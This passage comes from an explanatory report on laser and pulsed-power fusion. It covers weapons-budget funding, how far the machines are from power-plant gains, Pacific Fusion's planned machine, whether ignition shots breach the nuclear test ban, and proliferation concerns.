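Funding for the largest machines appears to come from weapons budgets. France and the United States both began planning a laser of more than a megajoule within about a year of suspending nuclear tests, and both put it under the organization responsible for their warheads. Energy policy does not explain why they built such similar lasers, since France gets most of its electricity from fission reactors and the United States less than a fifth. China, which stopped testing in 1996, appears to be building a very large laser facility at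 Mianyang. Japan has no nuclear weapons, and its scientists at Osaka have worked on laser fusion for decades with a laser much smaller than NIF.

The end of nuclear testing does not fully explain why France and the United States built similar lasers. French and American laser scientists have known each other's work for years, so the machines are alike partly because of shared ideas. In October 2025, for example, the CEA hosted a workshop on running large lasers that included staff from NIF, Omega, Sandia and Aldermaston. The CEA also began research on high-power lasers in the 1960s, long before France gave up testing. Britain carried out its last test in 1991 but never built a megajoule laser. It has maintained its warheads with the Orion laser, a share of Epure and close cooperation with the United States.

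## How far is this research from a power station?

No machine of this kind generates electricity. In a power station, each shot would have to release enough energy to recharge the machine and leave a large surplus to sell, and the machine would have to fire around the clock for decades. NIF's best result falls far short of the first requirement, and engineers have barely begun work on the second.

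### The gain a plant needs

The laser or pulsed-power machine that compresses the target is called the driver. Suppose it delivers an energy $E$. With a target gain of $G$, the target releases $GE$ as fusion energy. The plant collects this as heat, turns a fraction $\eta_{th}$ of it into electricity and sends a share $f$ of the electricity back to the driver. The driver then turns a fraction $\eta_d$ of what it receives into energy at the next target. To keep the plant running, that energy must equal $E$ again:

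$$f\,\eta_{th}\,\eta_d\,GE=E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G\,\eta_d\,\eta_{th}=\frac{1}{f}.$$

*Uniformity of fuel target implosion in Heavy Ion Fusion* (2015) assumes that a plant converts 40 percent of its heat and feeds back no more than a quarter of its electricity. If the driver is 10 percent efficient, the target gain has to be at least

$$G=\frac{1}{0.25\times0.10\times0.40}=100.$$

NIF's record is 4.1, about 24 times too low. Even this comparison flatters NIF, whose laser is less than 1 percent efficient. With the same assumptions about the rest of the plant, the gain needed depends heavily on the driver:

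| Driver | Efficiency | Target gain needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| NIF's laser | about 0.7% | about 1,500 |
| Typical laser drivers | 4–8% | 125–250 |
| Newer lasers without flash lamps, if they perform as hoped | 10% | 100 |
| Beams of heavy ions | 20–30% | 33–50 |

*Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) gives the figures for typical lasers and ion beams. Nobody has built an ion-beam driver powerful enough to ignite a target, so the higher efficiency given for ion beams is still a forecast.

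The facility gain is the target gain multiplied by the driver efficiency, and it has to be about 10 in this example. NIF's record is nearly 400 times lower. A facility gain of one would be a landmark but not enough to run a plant. A plant that converts 40 percent of its fusion energy into electricity needs a facility gain of 2.5 to recharge its driver, with nothing left for pumps, cooling or customers.

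A bigger laser would help, but experts disagree about how much. Sui and Lan (2024), in *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion*, say energy production needs a gain of 30 to 100 and think NIF's design will struggle to reach it. They propose a 10 MJ laser costing up to 20 billion yuan and expect it to reach a gain of about 30 with indirect drive. This figure assumes the target burns 45 percent of its fuel, but NIF's record shot burned about 12 percent. The company Pacific Fusion, in *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion*, estimates that scaled-up versions of NIF's earlier targets would need about 10 MJ to reach a gain of only 10. Pacific Fusion is developing a rival to laser fusion, and NIF's targets have since improved, so its estimate of the gain may be too low.

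### From a few hundred shots to a few hundred million

Turned into electricity at 40 percent efficiency, NIF's record yield of 8.6 MJ would give 3.4 MJ, or about one kilowatt-hour. A large power station needs much bigger shots, and far more of them. *Review of Heavy-Ion Inertial Fusion Physics* (2015) suggests 10 to 15 shots a second for a plant that delivers one gigawatt. At ten a second, with a quarter of the electricity going back to the driver, each shot must yield

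$$\frac{10^9\ \text{W}}{10\ \text{s}^{-1}\times0.75\times0.40}\approx330\ \text{MJ}.$$

That is 315 million shots in a year of continuous running. NIF averages 337.

The targets would also have to be very cheap. In this example, each shot sends about 28 kilowatt-hours to the grid, worth less than $3 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. That income has to pay for the whole plant as well as the target, so Nuckolls's old limit of a dollar a target still looks about right. Estimates for a NIF target run to more than $10,000. A plant would also need more than 800,000 targets a day, all nearly flawless.

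Tritium supply is another problem. Tritium is scarce in nature because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years, and a one-gigawatt plant would burn roughly half a kilogram a day. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the target chamber with a blanket containing lithium. When a neutron strikes a lithium-6 nucleus, the two turn into helium and tritium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. To make up for decay and losses, the blanket must produce more than one tritium nucleus per fusion on average, even though some neutrons miss the lithium.

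Pacific Fusion calculates that a thick enough blanket of molten salt containing lithium and beryllium could do this. Its calculation treats the chamber as simple layers, but a real chamber needs openings for targets and power, and a laser plant also needs clear paths for its beams. These gaps leave less room for lithium.

The chamber has to withstand a shot equivalent to about 80 kilograms of high explosive, ten times a second. Roughly four-fifths of the energy leaves as neutrons, which pass through the wall into the blanket and gradually damage the wall's structure. X-rays and debris carry the rest and strike the wall's surface. Between shots, the plant has to clear the debris, restore the vacuum and put a new target in exactly the right place, which research machines have hours to do.

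### Livermore's power-plant project

Livermore started designing a power plant before NIF had achieved ignition. Its Laser Inertial Fusion Energy (LIFE) project began in 2008 with a hybrid design, in which fusion neutrons would split atoms in a surrounding layer of uranium or other fission fuel. The fission would multiply the energy from each shot and so reduce the gain required. Around 2009, after talking to electricity companies, the team switched to a fusion-only plant that would deliver about one gigawatt.

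LIFE's plan to replace flash lamps with diodes was a plausible way to improve on NIF's inefficient laser. Flash lamps waste most of their light because the laser glass absorbs only some colours, whereas diodes can emit close to the right colour. Mercury, a test laser at Livermore that used diodes, reached about 10 percent efficiency. In 2008 it fired ten times a second for hours, although at only 50 joules a shot.

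The LIFE project depended on NIF achieving ignition soon. When NIF's first campaign missed that goal in 2012, LIFE had no working target to build a plant around, and it ended in 2013. Robert McCrory, who directed the Laboratory for Laser Energetics at Rochester, thought overselling LIFE had done Livermore a disservice. NIF survived the failure because it was still useful to the weapons programme.

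### What ignition did for energy research

The December 2022 shot provided the proof of ignition that LIFE had lacked, so the remaining questions are mostly about efficiency, engineering and cost. The US Department of Energy began an inertial fusion energy programme that year and published a workshop report on the subject in 2023.

Private investors have moved faster. Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler count dozens of fusion start-ups, including some that use magnets to confine the fuel. Among the laser companies, Inertia opened its headquarters in Livermore in July 2026 (Strzemp, 2026, *Fusion energy company opens research HQ in Livermore*). Another, Xcimer Energy, is working on laser weapons as well as electricity.

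The companies' experiments are still very small compared with NIF's. In August 2026 the Californian company Fuse announced $1.27\times10^{12}$ neutrons from one shot, which it called a record for a commercial fusion company (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if the fuel contained tritium, that is less than 4 joules of fusion energy. NIF's record shot produced more than two million times as many neutrons.

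Fuse plans to start selling services before it has a power plant. Fuse (2026) describes its business as testing the effects of radiation while it works toward commercial fusion energy. It also announced a five-year research agreement with the Nevada National Security Sites, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons underground.

### Pacific Fusion's design

Pacific Fusion, founded in 2023, has the most ambitious plan of this kind. It is building a pulsed-power machine, the Demonstration System, that would work much like Sandia's Z but deliver about three times the current to a fusion target. The New Mexico Economic Development Department (2026) says the company has raised more than $900 million in private capital and describes the machine as "a research facility, not a power plant".

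The machine will have 156 modules, each with 640 capacitors, and will store about 80 MJ in total. Unlike Z, it needs no extra stages to shorten its pulse to about 100 nanoseconds, so it wastes less energy. In the company's design paper, about 8 MJ of the 80 MJ reaches the target, and 1 MJ of that heats and compresses the fuel. That would make the machine about 200 times as efficient as NIF at getting stored energy into the fuel.

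The target is a version of Sandia's MagLIF tube, 6 millimetres tall and lined with frozen deuterium and tritium. The paper compares two simulated targets with NIF's shot of February 2024:

| | NIF, February 2024 | Beryllium tube, simulated | Aluminium tube, simulated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy stored (MJ) | 330 | 80 | 80 |
| Energy delivered to target (MJ) | 2.2 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Fuel (milligrams) | 0.22 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
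| Share of fuel burned | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Yield (MJ) | 5.2 | 109 | 380 |
| Facility gain | 0.016 | 1.36 | 4.75 |

The company's best argument is that neither design has to burn a larger share of its fuel than NIF already has. The extra yield would come from using nearly 50 times as much fuel, which the machine can compress because it wastes less energy.

But NIF did this with a different kind of target, and no pulsed-power machine has come close to ignition. According to the paper, yield rises with the sixth power of the current, without counting heating by alpha particles. Tripling the current from 20 to 60 million amperes would multiply the yield by $3^6$, or 729, and raise Z's best published result, equivalent to at most 2.8 kilojoules with tritium, to about 2 megajoules. Most of the predicted yield therefore has to come from the fuel heating itself. In the simulations, this self-heating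 begins at 40 to 50 million amperes, at least twice what Z can send through such a target.

The two predicted yields also come from one-dimensional simulations, which assume a perfectly even implosion. NIF's poor early results are a reason for caution because, according to the same paper, explaining them took three-dimensional simulations that included flaws designers had not anticipated. Losing just over a quarter of its predicted yield would bring the beryllium target's facility gain below one, but the aluminium target has a much larger margin.

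Even if both predictions are right, neither target would be good enough for the plant in the earlier example. At 40 percent conversion, the beryllium target would return 44 MJ of electricity for the 80 MJ stored. The aluminium target would return 152 MJ, but more than half would go to recharging the machine. Pacific Fusion considers a third target sufficient for a power plant. In simulation, it has a yield of 816 MJ and a facility gain of at least 7, and it needs a current of 65 million amperes.

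### From one shot a day to one a second

The Demonstration System would fire about once a day. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Pacific Fusion*, Pacific Fusion co-founder Keith LeChien said in April 2025 that a later plant might deliver about 250 megawatts to the grid. If that plant fired once a second and used a quarter of its electricity to run itself, each shot would have to yield about 830 MJ, nearly a hundred times NIF's record.

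At the voltage planned in the design paper, the capacitors last about 100,000 shots, or a little over a day at one shot a second. The company wants components that last a billion shots on average, or about 30 years at that rate. Running the capacitors at roughly a third of the voltage might achieve this, but each would store only a ninth of the energy, so the machine would need nine times as many as the roughly 100,000 already in the design. The company also hopes to develop better capacitors and switches.

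Some of this work is under way with the weapons laboratories. Livermore and Pacific Fusion have fired a small prototype called Sirius more than 3,000 times, according to the American Nuclear Society's *LLNL and Pacific Fusion achieve 3,000-shot milestone with Sirius pulsed-power prototype* (2026). Sirius has four stages, while a full module has 32. A power plant firing once a second would reach 3,000 shots in 50 minutes.

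Each shot also destroys the target and the metal that carries current to it. Pacific Fusion admits that these parts currently cost far more than the energy from a shot would be worth, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fusion simplification demonstrated by Pacific Fusion and Sandia*. The company wants to replace the heavy metal near the target with thin sheets that are cheap to recycle, and to do without the external magnetic coils and heating laser that MagLIF uses.

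It has started to test simpler targets on Z, where it won four shots in a competition. One question was whether tubes made with a layer of aluminium would develop worse ripples than solid ones as they imploded. X-ray pictures showed no significant difference from earlier experiments with solid aluminium, for either a thin or a thick layer. This is evidence that cheaper tubes can implode cleanly, though it doesn't show whether they would ignite.

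### An energy company with a weapons customer

Pacific Fusion broke ground on a $1 billion campus in Albuquerque on 25 August 2026. The company aims to achieve a facility gain above one by 2030, with more than 100 MJ of fusion energy from a shot, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026). On 20 November, World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus* (2026) reported that the state had licensed the company to hold and use tritium there.

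Pacific Fusion's schedule is tight. The company hopes to finish all 156 modules by roughly the end of 2027, according to News-Bulletin's *Los Lunas, Pacific Fusion celebrate opening manufacturing hub*, and it expects the machine to start producing intense bursts of energy in 2028. At the groundbreaking, it had yet to demonstrate one full-scale module, which was its next technical milestone.

NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company at the same ceremony. It covers possible collaboration on high-yield fusion, high-energy-density science, pulsed power, materials and simulation. NNSA (2026) calls it a first step and says that any specific projects or funding will need separate agreements. Williams said that such partnerships could expand "capabilities that support the nuclear deterrent".

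Pacific Fusion is openly looking for that work. In *Advancing national security with high-yield fusion*, the company offers the US government and approved industrial partners survivability testing, research on thermonuclear burn and measurements of materials under pressure. Meezan's (2025) slides for the company also list transportable systems for testing radiation effects among the products it is developing.

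High yields would make survivability tests much more realistic. A shot of 109 MJ would release about 30 times as many neutrons as the NIF shot that irradiated plutonium in October 2025. A sample could sit more than five times as far from the target and still receive the same dose. At that distance, the neutrons would cover 30 times the area, so researchers could expose whole components instead of the small samples that NIF's holder takes. The aluminium target's predicted yield of 380 MJ would also exceed the 200 MJ that NNSA wants from a future machine, but the beryllium target's yield would not.

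The Wall Street Journal's report on the project, published on 9 September 2026, concentrated on nuclear weapons. According to *Fusion energy's pivot to nuclear weapons* (Dinneen, 2026), it did not mention electricity, while many other reports had focused on clean energy and overlooked the weapons work. Dinneen thinks the company's first customer may well come from weapons research. The company could lease or even sell its machine to the government if the power plant never worked.

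### Who is subsidising whom?

History supports the view that weapons money subsidises energy research. The weapons budget paid for NIF and Z, and therefore for the proof of ignition and the experiments behind Pacific Fusion's design. LeChien writes in *The invention of Sirius and what we've learned from 3,000 shots* (2026) that the national laboratories built the foundation of the American fusion industry, and that many of Pacific Fusion's staff used to work there. Fusion companies could now also earn income from weapons customers before they can sell electricity. Dinneen reports that Fuse's website quotes a former NNSA administrator on the prospect of "massive revenue through nuclear effects testing along the way".

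The opposite view is that hopes for clean energy win support for weapons research. Pacific Fusion's investors include Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a fund that backs climate technology, and they are paying for a machine that could do work NNSA wants done. Sandia has studied an upgrade to Z for higher yields, but it is unclear whether the government will pay for one. According to Pacific Fusion (2026), Los Alamos director Thomas Mason said at the groundbreaking that such partnerships would give the laboratory access to new experimental conditions.

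Some weapons experts make this argument openly. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Publication Notice* (2026), Paul Hommert, a former director of Sandia, and Bob Webster, a former deputy director of Los Alamos, published a column on such partnerships in July 2026. In Dinneen's summary, they see the partnerships as a chance to draw talent and money from commercial fusion into weapons research. But leading researchers have also left the national laboratories for fusion companies, which offer better pay and a mission many find more appealing.

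Both views are partly right. Weapons budgets paid for most of the basic physics, and private energy investors are now paying for a machine that weapons scientists could use. But the two groups now need different things. Weapons researchers can use a machine that fires once a day, destroys expensive hardware and relies on purchased tritium, so they have little reason to pay for cheap targets, durable chambers or a shot every second. If the Demonstration System works as planned in 2030, it could be useful to NNSA almost immediately, but its owners would still have to do most of the engineering for a power station.

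## Does a contained fusion explosion break the nuclear test ban?

States that join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) promise in Article I not to conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. When a capsule at NIF ignites, nuclear reactions release megajoules of energy in less than a billionth of a second. Critics have argued since before NIF was finished that Article I prohibits such ignition.

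The Clinton administration considered a treaty definition of "nuclear explosion" unnecessary and probably problematic, according to *Article I*, a chapter of the official analysis that it sent to the Senate in 1997. The chapter instead gives examples of permitted activities, including computer modelling, pulsed reactors, pulsed-power experiments and "inertial confinement fusion (ICF) and similar experiments".

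Strictly speaking, no country can break the CTBT yet, because it is not in force. It must first be ratified by 44 named states, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists nine whose ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States signed on 24 September 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification on 13 October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Ignition Facility*. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty is generally expected not to defeat its purpose before it enters into force, and the United States still observes its own moratorium. The practical question is whether ignition shots are compatible with the ban, which has 188 signatures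 according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

### The argument from the words

Hisham Zerriffi, a scientist at the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, made the case against NIF while the laser was under construction, at a conference his institute held at the United Nations in New York. In *Legality of laser fusion under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, Zerriffi (2000) argued that the treaty bans nuclear explosions by any state, with no exception for small ones or ones in a laboratory, and that NIF's purpose was to produce small thermonuclear explosions.

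Zerriffi proposed ignition as the dividing line between legal and banned fusion explosions. He compared it to criticality, the point at which a fission chain reaction can sustain itself, and added that an igniting target releases more energy than the laser puts in. Older lasers such as Nova would be legal under this rule because they produced fusion without ignition. The National Ignition Facility would have first violated the ban in August 2021 if the criterion is self-heating, which is the closer parallel to criticality, or in December 2022 if the criterion is releasing more energy than the laser puts in.

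After the 2022 shot, Zerriffi's colleague Arjun Makhijani wrote for the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research that the legal question had become more pressing. He noted that John Nuckolls, who conceived the method, had freely called laser-driven fusion an explosion. He also recalled that Senator Tom Harkin asked the Department of Energy about the issue in October 1999, two weeks after the Senate's vote. The department replied that "NIF experiments are not nuclear explosions" but, according to Makhijani, avoided saying whether a planned energy release equal to ten pounds of TNT would be one.

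John Burroughs of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy agrees with them about the text. In *Nuclear Fusion "Breakthrough"?* (2023), he sees "no question" that ignition at NIF is a nuclear explosion. *US groups call for NIF closure* (Hatcher, 2002) reports that his organization and the Institute used this reading in 2002 to accuse the United States and France of violating the treaty. They also accused Britain, which had helped to pay for NIF, and Germany and Japan, whose companies supplied laser glass. The second paragraph of Article I forbids states to encourage or take part in a nuclear explosion, which is presumably why the groups included the suppliers' countries.

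NIF's use for energy research does not exempt it from the test ban. The CTBT's phrase "any other nuclear explosion" comes from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose negotiators wanted to stop countries from passing off militarily useful explosions as peaceful ones. China sought an exception for peaceful explosions during much of the CTBT negotiations but eventually gave it up. Ignition shots are therefore legal only if they are not "nuclear explosions" in the CTBT's sense. A ban on them would also cover a laser-fusion power station, which would set off ten a second.

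The critics have the better case on the wording alone. "Any other" is very broad, and most people would call a sudden release of nuclear energy that destroys its target an explosion. But the text is slightly less clear than Zerriffi suggests. Some research reactors produce short bursts in which the fission chain reaction grows rapidly until heat shuts it down. Jones and von Hippel (1998), in *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT*, think these bursts are too unlike a weapon to worry supporters of the ban. So even people who want a strict treaty accept that some fast releases of nuclear energy are not nuclear explosions.

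### Why zero yield is about fission

The negotiators argued at length about very small fission tests, called hydronuclear tests. Chemical explosives compress a weapon's core that contains too little plutonium for a full explosion, so a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy. According to the Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, the United States wanted an understanding among the five recognized nuclear powers that tests could continue if they released no more energy than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. The United States had carried out hydronuclear tests during an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961. China feared that it lacked the technology for them and wanted to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy.

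In August 1995 President Clinton gave up the four-pound allowance and committed the United States to a "zero-yield" treaty. France made the same commitment that year, according to *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the negotiations. Under the US standard, zero yield means that an experiment must not produce a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. The Arms Control Association says all five powers understand the ban this way. The ban cannot cover all fission, because a few nuclei split even in a piece of plutonium on a shelf.

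The reason for drawing the line there is how fast a chain reaction grows. Suppose each fission causes $k$ more. If $k$ is less than one, a single fission leads to a total of

$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

fissions, and the chain dies out. With $k=0.9$, the total is only ten. If $k$ is two, the number doubles with each generation. A fission releases about 180 million electronvolts, so four pounds of TNT corresponds to about $2.6\times10^{17}$ fissions, which takes about 58 doublings from a single fission. Another 22 doublings would multiply the energy by four million, to more than 7 kilotons. In a real hydronuclear test, the core flies apart before this can happen, but it has already done much of what a bomb's core does. Its designers can learn a lot about the bomb from a very small yield.

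A fusion capsule cannot produce a bomb-sized explosion because it holds too little fuel. Fusing all the fuel in the December 2022 capsule would have released only as much energy as about 17 kilograms of TNT. The plutonium samples that NIF exposed to neutrons in 2025 weighed only grams, far too little for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Energy alone is therefore a poor guide to military value, but the comparison with TNT is still striking. At 4.184 MJ per kilogram:

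| Energy release | MJ | TNT equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|
| NIF, December 2022 | 3.15 | 0.75 kg |
| Four-pound limit proposed for hydronuclear tests | 7.6 | 1.8 kg |
| NIF's record, April 2025 | 8.6 | 2.1 kg |
| NIF after its upgrade, as forecast | 30 | 7.2 kg |
| Pacific Fusion's beryllium target, simulated | 109 | 26 kg |
| 100-kiloton weapon | 418 million | 100,000 tonnes |

The weapon releases nearly 50 million times as much energy as NIF's record shot. Yet that shot was larger than the biggest fission test the United States had wanted to keep. It also exceeded the threshold for a nuclear detonation in the Department of Energy's rules, which Zerriffi reports as a very rapid nuclear reaction that releases energy equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT. A department's internal rule does not determine what a treaty means, but it makes the flat denial sent to Harkin harder to defend.

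The chain-reaction standard also cannot fully define what the treaty bans. It would allow exploding a hydrogen bomb with no fission stage, whatever the yield, because fusion fuel has no fission chain reaction. Nobody has built such a "pure fusion" bomb, but Jones and von Hippel consider it obvious that the treaty would prohibit exploding one.

Garwin took "zero" to cover fusion as well as fission, however small the yield. Applied literally, this would ban even the Z machine's deuterium shots, whose 12 joules equal about three milligrams of TNT. But Garwin did not go that far. He thought the treaty was clearly meant to prevent explosive releases that could serve as a weapon or lead to one, which would allow a laser in a building but not a fusion bomb.

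### What governments accepted

The official American defence of NIF starts with a different treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them or any other "nuclear explosive device". At a conference to review the treaty in 1975, Switzerland asked whether this promise ruled out laser fusion.

The American reply, which Jones and von Hippel reproduce, concerned reactions that lasers or particle beams start in millimetre-sized pellets. It described the energy as "non-destructively contained within a suitable vessel" and concluded that such an energy source was not a nuclear explosive device. The reply set no limit on yield but said that its conclusion rested on the current understanding of an early-stage technology. Other governments seem to have raised few objections, and laser fusion research spread to Germany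 and Japan. In 1997 the Clinton administration cited the statement to the Senate as the reason energy releases at NIF would not be nuclear explosions under the CTBT.

Zerriffi and Burroughs both reasonably object to this step, because the NPT restricts who may possess a device, while the CTBT restricts what anyone may explode. A stadium-sized laser is not an explosive device in any useful sense, but its target may still explode. The 1975 statement is more valuable as evidence that governments had known for two decades how the United States regarded laser fusion.

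In June 1995, during the CTBT negotiations, India tried to ban contained fusion explosions. It proposed prohibiting any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing fissile or fusion material with chemical explosives "or other means". The Natural Resources Defense Council's *NRDC Comments on The National Ignition Facility (NIF)* (1995) cited the proposal to correct a draft government study's claim that no country had ever objected to the American position. The council was a critic of NIF, but it disagreed with India and preferred a ban only on compression by chemical explosives or propellants, which would not have covered lasers.

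The final treaty, which India never signed, contains neither version. This helps the American case somewhat, because the negotiators could have adopted a text banning ignition shots and did not. But they did not adopt an explicit exemption either.

Germany stated its position more openly. When it signed the CTBT, it declared that nothing in the treaty should hinder research on "controlled thermonuclear fusion and its economic use". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* prints the declaration and records no objections to it. Germany was defending energy research and did not mention weapons laboratories. But a capsule explodes the same way whoever pays for it, so a government that accepted the German declaration would find it hard to argue that the same shot at Livermore was a nuclear explosion.

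The Clinton administration told the Senate that all the negotiating parties clearly understood that American stewardship would continue, including experiments that released nuclear energy. It based this on Clinton's public announcement of August 1995. Burroughs points out that the negotiating record is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether other governments agreed or merely said nothing. He suspects that the United States reached an understanding with key allies. Makhijani said in 2002 that there was some evidence that a few states had made an agreement the others did not know about. According to Zerriffi, John Holum, a senior State Department official, told the New York Times that he believed the negotiations had dealt with the issue but that it was still a fair question.

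Despite these gaps, what governments have done favours the US position. The United States stated that position publicly before the treaty opened for signature, France was planning a similar laser, and the well-known accusations of a violation have come from private organizations. Other governments' silence would be stronger evidence if they had a proper place to object. Once the treaty is in force, its members could raise the matter at a review conference or ask for an opinion from the International Court of Justice. Burroughs concedes that critics cannot currently show "an indisputable violation", though he considers the experiments illegitimate because NIF belongs to a weapons programme.

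### What the ban is for

Burroughs's charge of illegitimacy depends on the treaty's purpose. According to the preamble, ending nuclear explosions constrains the improvement of nuclear weapons and ends the development of advanced new types. An experiment that helps designers improve a warhead works against that aim, even if it is legal. Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues made this argument in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (1995), before the treaty existed. They wrote that laboratory substitutes for underground tests were contrary to "the spirit, if not the letter" of a ban.

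During the negotiations, India wanted the preamble to name ending the improvement of nuclear weapons as the treaty's "principal objective", and Pakistan made a similar proposal. According to the Acronym Institute, the idea had considerable support, but India won only a provision that review conferences should consider whether the preamble's aims were being met. Iran complained when it signed the treaty that it banned explosions but left other ways of developing weapons "wide open".

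The US administration told the Senate that the treaty allowed the country to design, develop and produce nuclear weapons as long as it did not explode them. Garwin likewise said the treaty banned explosions, not weapons development, although he expected the lack of tests to limit what designers would dare to build.

It is therefore hard to single out NIF on the basis of its purpose. The laser helps Livermore certify the W87-1, but so do supercomputers and X-ray machines, and no one thinks the treaty bans those. Zerriffi argues that ignition shots are worse than other laboratory work because ignition could lead to pure fusion weapons, the sort of new type that the preamble is meant to prevent. He accepts that NIF is not a weapon and cannot show how to make one, but he thinks it shows that the physics is possible, because its targets use no plutonium or uranium yet release more energy than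 the laser supplies.

This concern is real, but it applies only weakly to NIF. The 1975 exemption rested on the assumption that nobody could shrink a high-powered laser and its energy supply to fit on a missile, and the lasers needed for ignition have since become enormous. The American argument about purpose is stronger for NIF than for fusion machines that might become portable.

### Higher yields and other machines

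Zerriffi worried that without a limit on yield, the exemption could grow from tens of pounds of TNT to hundreds or thousands. NIF's planned upgrade will raise this issue, since a yield of 30 MJ would equal nearly 16 pounds of TNT, more than the ten pounds in Harkin's unanswered question.

Higher yields at NIF do not change the answer much. The United States announced its position when it expected much higher yields from NIF than the laser has achieved so far. *The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT* (Jones, Kidder and von Hippel, 1998) put NIF's goal at up to tens of kilograms of TNT, so governments that did not challenge the US position in the 1990s had reason to expect shots larger than the 2025 record. A 30 MJ shot would also still meet the conditions of the 1975 statement, because it would use a laser and a tiny capsule in a chamber that survives the explosion.

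Containment alone would be a poor criterion, because engineers can build a stronger chamber for a bigger explosion. The power station that Nuckolls studied in 1957 would have contained the explosions of half-megaton bombs in a cavern, yet the CTBT would plainly ban such a station. The size of the pellet and the kind of machine that compresses it matter too.

The status of pulsed power is less certain than that of lasers. The 1975 statement covers only lasers and particle beams, and the Z machine uses neither. The 1997 list includes pulsed-power experiments and "similar experiments" to inertial fusion, but Jones and colleagues explain that "similar experiments" was vague because the Clinton administration could not agree on what it covered. The weapons laboratories argued that if lasers could cause small fusion explosions, simpler and cheaper machines should be allowed to do the same. Arms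 control officials feared that some of those machines could be made small enough to carry.

Los Alamos and a Russian weapons laboratory were working on a design in which electric generators powered by high explosives would drive a metal cylinder to crush magnetized fusion fuel. Jones and von Hippel estimated that such a device would weigh about three tons and might release fusion energy equal to 0.2 to 2 tons of TNT. Its blast would be no better than that of the same weight of ordinary explosive, but its neutrons could deliver a lethal dose to people 200 to 500 metres away in the open. They saw this as a possible weapon, though Jones and colleagues found no immediate danger that the unclassified research would lead to a militarily attractive one.

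Both articles recommended temporary limits until governments had reviewed the question openly. Garwin proposed capping fusion driven by high explosives at about $10^{14}$ neutrons, equivalent to roughly a tenth of a gram of TNT. Ray Kidder, the physicist who had run Livermore's first laser fusion programme, suggested banning tritium in fusion implosions unless lasers or particle beams drove them, because deuterium alone gives enough neutrons for measurements but is very hard to ignite.

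Pacific Fusion's planned machine would use capacitors to compress a target containing tritium, with a yield equal to at least 24 kilograms of TNT. Kidder's proposal, as Jones and von Hippel report it, would forbid this. The version that Kidder published with them later in 1998 would allow it, because that version restricts only machines that run on chemical explosives. The later version makes more sense as a rule against portable weapons, since a building full of capacitors is no more portable than NIF. But neither proposal became an international rule, so the case for allowing a pulsed-power machine that ignites its fuel would rest mainly on the brief American list from 1997.

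## Do the facilities spread weapons knowledge or feed an arms race?

Legal experiments can still make the world more dangerous. Critics make two charges against fusion research, either of which could be true without the other. Some say it helps more countries build nuclear weapons, or build better ones. Others say it drives the existing nuclear powers to compete with each other.

### What another country could learn

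A country that wants nuclear weapons needs knowledge, equipment, materials and experienced people. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) has a chapter on how inertial fusion might help a country acquire these. The panel focused mainly on future power plants, but it concluded that research facilities such as NIF were likely to be the greater concern.

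Researchers at NIF can try many kinds of target and use instruments designed to reveal the physics, whereas a power plant would fire one kind of target repeatedly and use instruments chosen to keep it running. NIF researchers also publish much of what they find, and plasma physicists around the world can use the results to check their own theories and computer codes. Some of that work is relevant to thermonuclear weapons.

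This knowledge would be most useful to a country that already had simple fission bombs and wanted more powerful ones, a step known as vertical proliferation. A first bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and NIF's published physics supplies neither. But the panel judged that no fusion facility could adequately replace nuclear tests for a country that had never exploded a thermonuclear device. Designers elsewhere could learn from NIF's papers how a capsule burns, but without Livermore's records of past tests, they might still not know whether their code modeled a warhead correctly.

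In 2011, Robert Goldston and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University argued that countries without nuclear weapons could use unclassified fusion research to develop them, according to *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026). They expected success at NIF to lead to much more laser fusion research worldwide, and therefore more proliferation risk.

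The panel agreed that knowledge would spread, whatever the United States decided. It considered indirect drive more sensitive than direct drive, because a hohlraum's physics is closer to a weapon's. But it thought that faster computers and a growing scientific literature might eventually make the distinction irrelevant. The classified codes, which weapons scientists have calibrated against real nuclear weapons, would still need protecting. If a commercial plant relied on such a code to design its targets, its staff might learn how the code worked. The panel also worried that a plant abroad would train local staff to handle tritium and teach them what it takes to ignite a capsule. It was unsure whether they would learn more than they could from published papers.

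Much of the science has been public for decades. The US government classified everything about inertial fusion in 1964, released nearly all work on direct drive by August 1974, and declassified nearly all laboratory experiments in December 1993. An official review in 1991 had recommended releasing most information on capsules that absorb less than 10 MJ. NIF's capsule absorbed about 0.26 MJ in the December 2022 shot, far below that limit. Some codes and target designs are still secret.

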